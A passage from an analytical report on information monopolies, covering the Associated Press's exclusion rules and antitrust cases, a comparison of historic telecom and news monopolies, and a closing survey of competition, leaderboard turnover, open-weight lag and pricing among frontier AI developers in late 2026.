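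Ending the territories brought less competition than one might expect. In the ten years after 1934, Reuters gained only 32 American clients and got no further inland than Chicago. Time blamed a widespread suspicion that Reuters was an arm of the British government. Silberstein-Loeb also argues that cooperation between agencies was an effective way to pay for international news. If so, exchanging news made economic sense even without the territories, which would explain why the AP and Reuters kept doing it after they stopped dividing markets.

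How long the cartel's control lasted depends on which arrangement you count. The original division of the world lasted 44 years, until 1914. The division between Reuters and the AP lasted until 1934, and the European exchange until 1939.

### The Associated Press and Western Union

American newspapers had used the name Associated Press for their joint news services since 1848. After Western Union bought its main rivals in 1866, it carried AP news at reduced rates. In return, AP newspapers used Western Union's lines and refused to support competing telegraph companies. As a result, a new agency had to pay more than the AP to send the same dispatch, and a new telegraph company could not get the AP's business, though the AP was the country's largest regular customer for long-distance messages. Reformers who wanted a postal telegraph attacked the two as a single monopoly.

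In 1892 the AP became an Illinois corporation, and the next year it secured the cartel's news for the United States. Its main competitor, the United Press, went bankrupt in 1897. A different company with the same name later troubled the Allied Agencies.

### The Illinois ruling of 1900

The AP's contracts kept its members loyal. In March 1893 the Inter-Ocean, a Chicago newspaper, agreed to take the AP's night report for 92 years at $102 a week. The AP promised not to supply any additional newspaper in the Inter-Ocean's territory without its consent, and the Inter-Ocean promised not to exchange news with any agency that the AP's directors declared "antagonistic".

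The directors gave that label to the New York Sun and its associated news services, but the Inter-Ocean bought news from them. After two other Chicago newspapers complained, the AP called a meeting to consider punishing the Inter-Ocean. The Inter-Ocean asked the courts to stop the AP from cutting off its news, and lost twice before the case reached the state's highest court.

In *Inter-Ocean Publishing Co. v. Associated Press* (1900), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the AP had to sell its news to every newspaper that wanted to buy it, without discrimination. It ruled this way mainly because the AP's charter allowed it to build telegraph lines, a business with a duty to serve everyone, and because the AP had made itself so important to newspapers that the public had an interest in how it operated. The court also struck down the ban on members dealing with "antagonistic" agencies, partly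 because the ban would have left them no other source against which to check the AP's reports.

The AP escaped the ruling by leaving Illinois, much as Standard Oil had moved to New Jersey after it lost in Ohio. Within a few months its directors formed a new AP in New York and transferred the business to it. They used a New York law for membership associations, which the legislature amended in 1901 to cover news gathering. Courts in New York and Missouri also took a narrower view of an agency's duties than the Illinois court had. The public-service rule therefore applied to the AP only briefly.

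### How members kept out local rivals

Under the Illinois by-laws, some members could veto a new member in their area. Under the New York by-laws, they had a "right of protest" instead. If a member used it, the applicant needed the votes of four-fifths of all members. The AP's lawyers thought this was as close to the old veto as the AP could safely get.

Of the 603 original members of the New York association, 278 had a protest right. These rights covered all but one of the 25 largest cities and often extended to a radius of 60 miles. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 100 membership applications that went to a vote over a protest right between 1900 and 1928. Only six succeeded, all from towns where the protesting member did not publish a newspaper. The AP then extended the right to every member who had belonged for at least five years. Only four more such applications came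 to a vote between 1929 and 1941, and all failed.

Excluding rivals raised the members' costs. The AP charged each city according to its population and divided the bill equally among the members there that published at the same time of day. If the charge for morning papers in a city was $60,000, a single member paid all of it, but would have paid only $30,000 if a rival morning paper had been admitted. The AP also lost a source of local news.

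Members evidently valued exclusive membership. In the 1930s or early 1940s, the owners of one AP newspaper paid more than $300,000 for a second membership only to keep it from their main competitor. The AP behaved less like a firm trying to grow than like an alliance of local newspapers, each trying to protect its position in its own city.

The AP also required each regular member to give it any spontaneous local news, such as a train wreck or a tornado, and barred it from giving that news to other agencies. More than 1,200 newspapers were in effect reporting for the AP free of charge, while its competitors had to find and pay part-time correspondents in the same places.

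These rules also helped the AP's competitors. A newspaper that the AP turned away still needed national and foreign news, so it bought from the new United Press or from the International News Service (INS), which began in 1909 as a supplier to William Randolph Hearst's newspapers. The trial court in the later antitrust case accepted that the AP's refusal to serve outsiders had fostered other agencies to some extent. Bell's refusal to connect independent telephone exchanges may have had a similar effect.

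### Can anyone own the news?

Newspapers that could not join the AP may still have got its news indirectly. During the First World War the British government barred the International News Service (INS) from its cables, which made it harder for INS to report the fighting. The AP accused INS of bribing employees of AP newspapers to pass on news, persuading members to break their contracts, and copying AP reports from public notice boards and early editions.

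Time zones allowed the International News Service (INS) to copy the AP's news. Most foreign news reached the United States through New York, and AP newspapers there published it hours before newspapers in the west went to press. INS could buy an early edition and telegraph the facts to its client newspapers in California, which could print them as soon as the local AP newspapers did, and sometimes sooner. The AP spent about $3.5 million a year gathering news, while copying it cost INS little more than the price of a telegram.

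Lower courts had already ordered INS to stop the bribery and the breaches of contract. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether INS could keep copying published news. INS argued that news belonged to everybody once a newspaper had printed it. The Court partly agreed. Copyright could protect the wording of an article, but nobody could own the facts, and readers were free to pass them on.

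Between competing agencies, however, the Court called news "quasi-property" and held that INS could not sell fresh news that the AP had paid to gather. The ban lasted only until the news had lost its commercial value, and an agency could still use a rival's story as a tip for its own reporting.

The AP's complaint was much like that of AI developers who object to distillation. The ruling protected every agency, but it probably helped the AP most, because the AP gathered the most news and refused to sell it to some newspapers. After the ruling, INS and other competing agencies could no longer legally copy that news and resell it to those newspapers.

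### The exclusion of the Chicago Sun

In September 1941 Marshall Field, heir to a department-store fortune, applied for AP membership for a new morning newspaper, the Chicago Sun. The Chicago Tribune, whose publisher, Robert McCormick, sat on the AP's board, was then the city's only general morning newspaper. The Tribune and the Chicago Herald-American both held protest rights and refused to give them up. Field unsuccessfully offered the Herald-American $250,000 for a morning membership that it used only on Sundays.

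The Justice Department warned the AP early in 1942 that its rules broke antitrust law. At their annual meeting in April, members replaced the four-fifths vote with a simple majority but added new conditions for applicants who would compete with an existing member. Such an applicant had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and make those services available to its AP competitors on request. It also had to pay those competitors a tenth of everything that AP members publishing in its city at the same time of day had paid the AP since 1900. For a morning newspaper in Chicago, that came to $416,632. The same meeting rejected Field's application by 684 votes to 287.

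The government sued in August 1942 to strike down the admission rules and the duty to give local news only to the AP. It also objected to a contract under which the AP and the Canadian Press supplied news only to each other.

The AP replied that it did not have a monopoly, and on this point the facts were mixed. The figures below come from Judge Learned Hand (1943), in *United States v. Associated Press*, and describe the agencies in about 1941:

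| | Associated Press | United Press | INS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | about $12 million | nearly $7 million | $2.6 million |
| Share of U.S. morning newspapers | 81% | 40% | – |
| Share of morning circulation | 96% | 64% | – |
| Share of U.S. evening newspapers | 59% | 45% | – |
| Share of evening circulation | 77% | 65% | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many newspapers used two agencies. If every newspaper that took AP news counts as captured, the AP clearly controlled the supply of news to morning newspapers under the more-than-half rule. But the United Press also reached more than half of the circulation, so by that count the market had two controllers. Spending is a better measure here because it isn't counted twice. The AP accounted for about 56 percent of the three agencies' spending, a majority but not a complete monopoly.

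Newspapers could also succeed without the AP. The New York Daily News reached a circulation of 1.2 million before it joined, and the Chicago Sun was selling 327,000 copies a day by July 1942.

### Learned Hand's reasoning

Hand wrote for a special three-judge court, which ruled for the government two to one in October 1943. The judges decided the case without a trial, so they could use only facts that neither side disputed. They ignored the AP's long record of rejecting applicants and examined the rules instead.

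Hand thought the majority vote would not protect applicants. Few members would compete with any one applicant, but any member might later face a new rival in its own city. If it had voted to admit another member's competitor, it could expect no help in keeping out its own. He also rejected the AP's claim that the entry payment only covered a new member's share of its assets, since applicants who did not compete with any member paid nothing.

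The remaining question was whether keeping rivals out was illegal when they could buy news elsewhere. Hand answered that a monopolist seldom controls something his competitors cannot do without, and that his monopoly should be measured "by the handicap he can impose". For ordinary goods such as steel, he thought it would be a close question whether the handicap outweighed the members' right to enjoy what they had built.

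Hand thought news was different because the public also had an interest in it. Reporters and editors choose what to include, so two accounts of the same event are never the same. Readers of a newspaper without the AP would not get the AP's version and would have fewer ways to check what they read. The AP argued that people in Chicago could read its news in the Tribune. Hand replied that the Tribune's editors decided which dispatches to print, how much of each to cut and what headline to use.

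The AP's lawyers asked where this principle would stop, and whether a newspaper with the only good correspondent in a remote country would have to share that correspondent with everyone. Hand said the law often treats large and small cases differently, and that the AP was far beyond any reasonable limit. His answer covered the AP but gave other agencies little idea of when they would have to open their own services.

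The dissenting judge, Thomas Swan, thought Congress should decide this. He pointed out that the government had not shown that lack of AP membership had caused any newspaper to fail or prevented one from starting. This is a strong objection to the claim that the rules had destroyed competition, but a weaker one to Hand's argument, which required only that the AP could put an excluded newspaper at a disadvantage.

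### The Supreme Court and the First Amendment

In June 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision by five votes to three (Papers Past, *Move to Amend U.S. Anti-Trust Act*). Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court relied less than Hand's on the special character of news and treated publishers like any other businesses. More than 1,200 of them had agreed not to sell to their competitors, and Black held that this was a restraint of trade whether they sold news or food. It made no difference that the AP had not achieved a complete monopoly or that newspapers could survive without it.

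The AP also argued that applying antitrust law to newspapers violated the First Amendment. Black thought the amendment supported the opposite conclusion, because it assumed that news from many competing sources would benefit the public. It stopped the government from restricting publication, but it did not give private companies a right to do so. "Freedom to publish means freedom for all, and not for some," he wrote. The ruling did not force any newspaper to print anything. Black pointed out that the only compulsion to print came from the AP, whose by-laws required members to publish some of its news.

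Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, saw nothing wrong with members keeping what their own work and money had produced. The rules denied outsiders the AP's reports, but anyone could still gather the news. This argument is reasonable for a small group of newspapers but weaker for the AP, because an excluded newspaper could not have built a comparable service alone, and the AP's members could not legally sell it their local stories.

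Justice William Douglas agreed with the majority but stressed that the ruling was narrow. It stopped the AP from discriminating against its members' competitors, but it did not require the AP to serve everyone, as the Illinois judges had wanted in 1900, and it did not decide whether the AP was a monopoly.

### What changed after 1945

The AP changed its admission rules in November 1945 and then admitted the Chicago Sun by 949 votes to 34. McCormick himself seconded the motion, according to Time's *Second the Motion*. He told the members, "The Court will hold us in contempt if we don't elect the applicants." At the same time, the AP admitted Eleanor Patterson's Washington Times-Herald, which it had also turned down in 1942.

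After the AP's 1946 annual meeting, McCormick held an unofficial session where attendees voted 114 to 30 to ask Congress to exempt news agencies from antitrust law, as Time reported in *The Colonel's Caucus*. Congress did not grant the exemption.

Much of the AP's old structure survived. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Judgment* (1944) let the AP ask the court to lift several of the bans once it had changed its admission rules. The court lifted them in its *Modification of Judgment* (January 1946). The AP could again supply its news only to members, require them to keep their local news from other agencies, and make an exclusive agreement with the Canadian Press. The judges had objected to these arrangements only because competitors of existing members could not join the AP. The government had asked for a permanent ban on them, but the Supreme Court refused.

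The ruling did not bind the other agencies either. The United Press had contracts with 215 newspapers that entitled each paper to a payment if the agency signed up a local competitor. INS had similar contracts. When Hand wrote, one owner in each of 26 cities published all the daily newspapers and held an AP membership and such contracts with both other agencies. The AP could no longer make a new newspaper there pay its competitor, but the other two agencies still could under their contracts.

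The ruling also did not make the AP smaller. Hand had considered whether an open AP would drive the other agencies out of business. He thought it unlikely, and said it would not matter because no newspaper would be shut out of the AP. That addresses access, but it is hard to reconcile with his own argument that readers need several accounts of the same event.

The number of agencies fell. The United Press merged with INS in 1958 to form United Press International, which filed for bankruptcy in 1985. The opening of AP membership may have contributed, since newspapers that could join had less need of another supplier. The decline of evening newspapers, long the United Press's main customers, was probably more important. The AP remained a cooperative owned by American newspapers, and was now the only one of the three with both a full national service and secure finances.

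## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the seven monopolies lasted more than 40 years, and the two longest, in English printing and British telecommunications, lasted more than a century. The dates below follow the more-than-half rule where records of market share survive, and legal dates otherwise. News has two rows because the European cartel and the Associated Press (AP) controlled different markets and lost them in different ways.

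| Case | Start | End | Years | Main source of control | What ended it | What power survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers' Company | 1557 | 1695 | 138 | Royal charter and press laws | Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse | Ownership of titles to 1774, almanacs to 1775 |
| Western Union, telegrams | 1866 | 1938 or later | at least 72 | Buying rivals, exclusive railway contracts | The telephone | A shrinking telegram business |
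| British Post Office | 1870 | 1984 | 114 | Statute | Privatisation and licensed competition | British Telecommunications (BT) kept most of the market |
| British cables to the east | 1870 | 1927 | 57 | Landing rights, capital, cable-making skill | Short-wave radio | Joint ownership of cables and radio from 1929 |
| Bell under patents | 1879 | 1907 | 28 | Patents | Expiry, then new companies | The only national long-distance network |
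| Bell under regulation | 1913 | 1984 | 71 | Buying rivals, control of connections, regulators' approval | Antitrust settlement | Seven regional monopolies on local calls |
| European news cartel | 1870 | 1914 | 44 | Agreement to divide territories | First World War | Exchange of news among agencies |
| AP in the United States | 1897 | 1945 | 48 | Members' power to exclude rivals | Antitrust ruling | The largest news service |

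### How the durations change with the dates

The dates for the Stationers' monopoly run from the Company's charter to the end of the last press law. Counting instead from the 1586 decree, which let the Star Chamber punish outsiders, gives 109 years. Counting from the charter but leaving out the three gaps in the Company's legal backing gives 128.

The last available figure for Western Union's share is from 1938 and covers only telegrams. The company lost control of long-distance messages sooner, and certainly before 1945.

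The Post Office's period starts when it took over the telegraphs and ends when the government sold just over half of BT. For telephones alone, the period is 72 years counted from 1912, or at least 87 including the 1990s, when BT still had most of the market.

Beam radio reached Australia and India in 1927 and probably began to take most of the Australian traffic from the cables that year. Britain's share of the world's cable length fell below half between 1914 and 1923. The British-led cartel controlled the North Atlantic cables for only about 20 years.

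The two Bell rows depend on a disputed count for 1907. The usual count puts Bell slightly ahead of the independents, but *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, puts the independents slightly ahead in both 1907 and 1908. The table follows their count and has Bell regaining its majority by 1913. On the usual count, the two rows would be a single monopoly of about 104 years. Bell's patents protected it for only 15 years after its settlement with Western Union.

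The news cartel's period would be 64 years if counted until 1934, when Reuters and the AP stopped dividing territory. The AP's period starts when its main rival went bankrupt and ends in 1945, when its members lost the power to shut out competitors. Its share of the business did not collapse that year, so by the more-than-half rule alone its control has no clear end.

Choosing different start or end dates can therefore change a duration by decades, so the order of the middle rows means little. Still, seven of the eight durations are more than twice the 20 years that Japanese manufacturing leaders kept their position on average.

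### Four patterns

None of the four lessons people often draw from histories like these holds for every case here: that legal backing makes control last longer, that new technology ends it, that antitrust action comes late, and that power returns in a new form.

| Case | Legal backing lengthened control | New technology ended it | Antitrust came late | Power returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers' Company | Yes | No | No such law | Yes |
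| Western Union | No | Yes | Played no part | No |
| British Post Office | Yes | No | Played no part | Yes |
| British cables | Partly | Yes | Played no part | Yes |
| Bell under patents | Until 1894 | No | Played no part | Yes |
| Bell under regulation | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| European news cartel | No | Partly | Minor part | Partly |
| AP | No | No | Yes | Partly |

### Legal backing and political connections

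For most of their duration, the two longest monopolies had exclusive legal rights with no fixed end date. Bell's patents also gave it exclusive rights, but the law limited them to 17 years, and its patent monopoly is the shortest in the table. An open-ended right therefore seems to matter more than legal backing in general. The main exception is Western Union, whose monopoly lasted at least 72 years without an exclusive grant. Its railway contracts kept rivals off the best routes, much as a law would have.

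Faccio and McConnell's *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms* (2020) covers a far larger group. It compares the 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries around 1910, measured by shareholders' equity, with the 20 largest in 2018. Of the 1,115 firms in the earlier group, 152 (13.6 percent) were still in the top 20 in 2018. The paper counts a firm as politically connected if a director or top officer sat in parliament or the central government. In the 19 countries with data on connections, a large firm had a 10 percent chance of staying in the top 20, and a connection added 11.5 percentage points.

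Political connections helped mainly where a country restricted both foreign trade and foreign capital. Restricting only one made no detectable difference, presumably because a competitor needs both customers and money. In Zimbabwe, for example, the government made it a crime for a private business to build a mobile network, which protected a state carrier and another that belonged to the president's nephew. The entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa eventually entered the market anyway, and within two years his company was the country's largest mobile provider.

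Faccio and McConnell found that politically connected firms performed no better than others and often worse, so better performance does not seem to explain why they stay on top. Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power* describes a similar result for Italy, where market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. The closest evidence to an experiment also comes from Italy, where new laws in 1943–44 cut firms' ties to the fascist regime. *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (2025) finds that firms that lost their connections became much more likely to lose their leading position. The regime's fall probably hurt those firms in other ways too, so the laws may not explain all of the change.

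All this evidence is about firm size, and a large firm does not necessarily control its market. In the final journal version, Faccio and McConnell (2025) conclude only that connections "can play a role" when regulations restrict entry.

### Substitute technologies

Only Western Union and the cable companies lost control mainly because of a new technology. The Stationers lost control to more presses of the same kind, and Bell's first competitors sold ordinary telephones. Radio weakened the European news agencies, but the war had already broken up their original agreement.

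The law can also determine whether a new technology becomes a substitute. The telephone took long-distance messages away from Western Union, but British courts treated it as a kind of telegraph, which put it under the state's monopoly. A substitute does not necessarily bring competition, either. Western Union lost its business to another monopolist, and the British government helped put cables and radio under one owner.

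### Antitrust

Antitrust law ended Bell's control 71 years after the company regained its majority, and the AP's control 48 years after its main rival failed. It played a smaller part in the European cartel's decline by giving the AP a reason to leave. The printing monopoly predated such laws, and the British state owned or supported the Post Office and the cables.

In Bell's case the government intervened early, with the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, but it had relaxed its limits by 1917. In 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law.

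Haigh, Rose and Sallet, writing for the telephone's 150th anniversary in March 2026, warn that monopolies can wait out enforcers, because officials leave and political interest fades. They prefer measures that lower barriers without first requiring proof of wrongdoing. Their best example is number portability, the right to keep a telephone number when changing companies.

Intervening late is not always a mistake, though. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) models a new industry that many small firms enter at once. Each year, every small firm has some chance of learning to produce cheaply on a large scale. A few succeed, most of the rest leave, and the industry ends up with a handful of large firms. Beraja and Buera ask when a government that wants more competitors should subsidise the small firms.

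The right time to subsidize small firms depends on how much more cheaply large firms can produce. If the difference is enormous, small firms sell almost nothing and stay only for the chance of becoming large. Suppose a small firm loses 1 a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming large. If becoming the industry's second large firm is worth 80, that chance is worth 1.6 a year, and firms enter without help. If becoming the third is worth only 40, the chance is worth 0.8 a year, and they leave. A government that wants a third large firm can wait until there are two, then pay each small firm slightly more than 0.2 a year. If large firms have little cost advantage, small firms compete for customers from the start, and the subsidies have to start early.

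This result assumes that firms trust the government to act later, which Bell's history gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that large firms cannot block small ones. If they can, and antitrust does not stop them, Beraja and Buera find that the government must be ready to support rivals as soon as one firm becomes large, although a believable threat to do so may be enough. The historical monopolies are closer to this exception than to the main model, because Western Union's railway contracts, Bell's refusals to connect and the AP's protest rights all blocked competitors.

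Beraja and Buera also apply their model to 155 digital and AI industries in the United States. In the median industry, a large firm has about 40 times as many employees as a small one. The ratio for American carmakers, measured in cars sold, was 33 when the number of makers peaked. They conclude that governments can wait longer with most digital and AI industries than they could with cars. The comparison is weak because their car data include about 55 makers at the peak, while another count found about 275. Adding the missing small makers would probably raise the ratio for cars.

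### Power in a new form

This pattern fits the most rows, partly because "a new form" is so vague. A stricter test is whether the same organisation or its successor again held more than half of a related market. The Stationers pass through almanacs, the Post Office through BT, and the cable companies through the imperial radio services they took over. Bell passes because it recovered after its patents expired. The Baby Bells carried nearly all local calls, but each only in its own region. Western Union is the clear exception, because it never again controlled anything comparable.

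Organisations that kept power after their monopoly ended usually did so through something they had not lost with it. Booksellers went on claiming ownership of their titles after the Licensing Act lapsed, and BT still had the wire into almost every home after privatisation. Large firms seldom lose their place to new ones. Faccio and McConnell looked at the 20 largest firms in each of 52 countries in 2018 and found that 44 percent had already been in the top 20 in 2000. Another 49 percent were older firms that had grown into the top 20, and only 6 percent had started since 2000.

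### Innis and the margins

Harold Innis (1894–1952), a Canadian economic historian, used "monopoly of knowledge" to mean control over both the information people can get and how they interpret it. *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge* (Comor, 2017) explains his reasoning that rulers favour knowledge that helps them administer and neglect critical thinking at the margins of their society. They become less able to adapt, and a new medium can then upset the balance.

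The American telephone best fits Innis's argument that challengers come from the margins and use a new medium. Alexander Graham Bell worked outside Western Union, and his chief backer was a leading opponent of its monopoly. Short-wave radio fits poorly, because an established British company developed it and the Post Office ran the British end. Many other challengers, including the farmers' telephone cooperatives and the United Press, did come from the margins, but they used the same technology as the monopolist. The cases therefore support Innis's claim about where challengers come from better than his claim about new media.

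The cases are not a full test of Innis's argument, because he was writing about how whole societies think, not market shares. The Stationers, for example, controlled most English printing without controlling opinion. Comor also stresses that Innis described tendencies and warned against using his approach to make predictions.

### Wu's Cycle

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Master Switch* (2010) that history shows an "oscillation of information industries between open and closed", which he calls the Cycle. A new technology begins as something anyone can use, a company or cartel takes control of it, and eventually another invention opens the industry again. In *The end of Internet history?* (2010), Wu attributes the closing to network effects, economies of scale, high starting costs, and the wish of powerful people to stay powerful. He does not consider another closing certain, because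 the internet's design and the supply of venture capital might prevent it.

The sociologist Paul Starr objects in The American Prospect (2011) that nothing would make Wu's Cycle repeat, and that Wu considers only the United States in the twentieth century. The economic forces Wu describes explain why industries close, but not why or when they reopen. Starr also thinks that "open" and "closed" change meaning from chapter to chapter, and that book publishing does not follow the Cycle.

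English printing went through one turn of the Cycle, because anyone could print before 1557 and again after 1695. But no guild has controlled the presses since. The American telegraph also began with many companies and ended with one. But the telephone was closed from the start, by patents in the United States and soon by licences in Britain. When Western Union declined, the industry passed to Bell, another closed system. The closed periods in the table range from 28 to 138 years, so the Cycle is little help in predicting when the next turn will come.

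Decherney and colleagues show that openness in the telephone industry meant rival local networks after 1894, but after 1984 it meant that other companies could use a local network that was still a monopoly. Among the independent companies of the earlier period, farmers' cooperatives wanted cheap service, but many of the business-backed companies hoped to replace Bell as the monopolist.

### John on politics and law

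The historian Richard John argues in *Network Nation* (2010) that politics and law shaped American telecommunications more than technology did. Wolff reaches a similar conclusion about the telegraph, attributing Western Union's monopoly to its owners' choices. One way to test this is to compare places that had the same technology under different laws. Venice, where no printing monopoly lasted, had far more presses than London did under the Stationers. The telegraph became a private near-monopoly in the United States and a state monopoly in Britain. American telephone companies competed hard after 1894, while British ones needed the Post Office's permission.

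These comparisons support John on who controlled an industry and how long it stayed closed, but less on the final outcome. Both countries ended up with one dominant telephone system, one private and one public, which suggests that the wish to reach everyone on one network also mattered. The cables lost most of their traffic to radio on at least one main route, even though the British government badly wanted to keep them working. Of the three theories, John's explains the most rows, but it is the least specific, because almost any law or political decision can be counted as evidence for it.

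### Why the sample can mislead

Historians study these monopolies because they succeeded, which can make monopolies seem to last longer than they usually do. Suppose 100 firms each gain control of an information market and have a 5 percent chance of losing it every year. About half would lose control within 14 years, but about five would still have it after 60. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that monopolies last for generations, even though those firms had no advantage over the rest.

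The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, collected companies that people once thought unbeatable but that later declined. This is as misleading as choosing companies because they lasted. MySpace had 73 percent of visits to social networks in early 2008 and about 30 percent of the market by the end of 2009. Nokia and the grocery chain A&P also fell a long way. But Nokia reported only 40 percent of the world handset market at its height, and the five largest American grocery chains together had about 26 percent of the American grocery market in 1935, so neither company would count as a monopoly in this report.

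A fair sample would cover everyone who ever gained more than half of an information market, including Johannes of Speyer, whose Venetian printing monopoly ended within months, and many others now forgotten. The typical monopoly in that sample would almost certainly be shorter than the table suggests, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

The eight rows are also not independent evidence. Two concern the same company, and all but the European cartel come from Britain or the United States. The cases affected one another. Western Union gave the AP cheap telegrams and left the telephone to Bell. The money Britain paid for its inland telegraphs probably helped Pender raise capital for his cables, and Britain's nationalisation of the telephone encouraged the American Post Office to consider the same. A pattern that appears in five rows may therefore have only two or three separate causes.

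## Who controls frontier AI models in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models on sale in late 2026. None of them dominates its market as Western Union or the Bell System did, because rivals keep overtaking the leading model and cheaper models match it within months. Control is tighter over the chips and data centres that all AI developers need. Control is hardest to judge for models that companies do not release.

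### How long a model stays in front

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. At least five models held first place on it between late July and mid-November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first in late July, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead by 1 September. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it with 60.

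In November, Anthropic regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The leading model changed about once a month, but four of the five leaders came from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests on 27 October, so part of that month's change may be due to the new tests.

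Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index of many tests, gives a different picture of the preceding months, in which Google and OpenAI were about level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later. Google regained the lead in February 2026 and lost it to OpenAI after 14 days. The margins were tiny. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, each with an error range of about 151 to 161.

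Which model leads also depends on who is judging. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in mid-November, and Meta had the best model from a company other than Google, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model ranked 20th, 39 points behind the leader. On the usual Elo scale, voters would prefer the leader's answer to that model's about 56 percent of the time. Arena lists new models only after they have collected enough votes, so the ranking probably came too early to include Fable 5.2.

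Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tests of specialised work such as chip design and finance. So three rankings in one month had three different companies at the top.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai make most of the best ones. The usual measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

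*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

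Epoch AI did a similar calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. The average lag was four months when an open-weight model counted as having caught up once the closed model's lead was no longer statistically significant. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher raised the lag to six months.

Other estimates are longer, mostly because of the tests they use:

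| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of general ability | 4 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

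The institute's estimate comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the other cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests.

Developers can see the questions in a public test and tune their models to do well on them, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more than others. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions in October, the best closed model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 12 points. On the older tests, the gap between closed and open-weight models had been 3 points.

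The lag is therefore probably at least three or four months, and six months or more is plausible for demanding work. Both are much shorter than the 17 years for which each of Bell's patents kept out competing telephones. One possible reason the lag is so short is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### More developers and lower prices

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* has the best evidence on how many companies compete. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453.

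A company with a handful of customers adds as much to these counts as one with millions, so the OECD also looks at which models are worth buying. It compares each model's price with a quality score based on common tests. A model is on what the OECD calls the economic frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less. Suppose one model scores 60 and costs $16, a second scores 57 and costs $4, and a third scores 55 and costs $6. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not because the second is better and cheaper.

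The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stay on it for only a few months. But a cheap, mediocre model can reach this frontier, so the eight developers don't necessarily all compete for the hardest work.

Prices fell too. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). According to *AIKoD data*, the OECD database combines the two as

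price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient.

The coefficient presumably allows for the extra tokens that some models write while working out an answer. With a coefficient of 1, a model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a price of $4. The OECD finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

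*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and finds that prices fell roughly a thousandfold. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date and the adjustment for quality, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The paper also finds that turnover among the leading developers is frequent and that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones.

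### Usage and revenue

Market shares would be more conclusive than any of these measures, but the OECD notes that they are hard to obtain. They would also depend on whether one counted tokens or revenue.

Tokens measure how much text models process, which can differ greatly from what customers spend. If open-weight models handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would earn only about 9 percent of the revenue.

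### Why tasks can cost more as tokens get cheaper

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens, but a newer model that does more work uses a million tokens on a task where the old one used 100,000. The task then costs $2 instead of $1.

Anthropic's best models have come to cost more per task even as the company has cut prices. Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than its predecessor, although Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Anthropic then cut its token prices for Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Yet the cost per task in the Intelligence Index doubled, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis'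 *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

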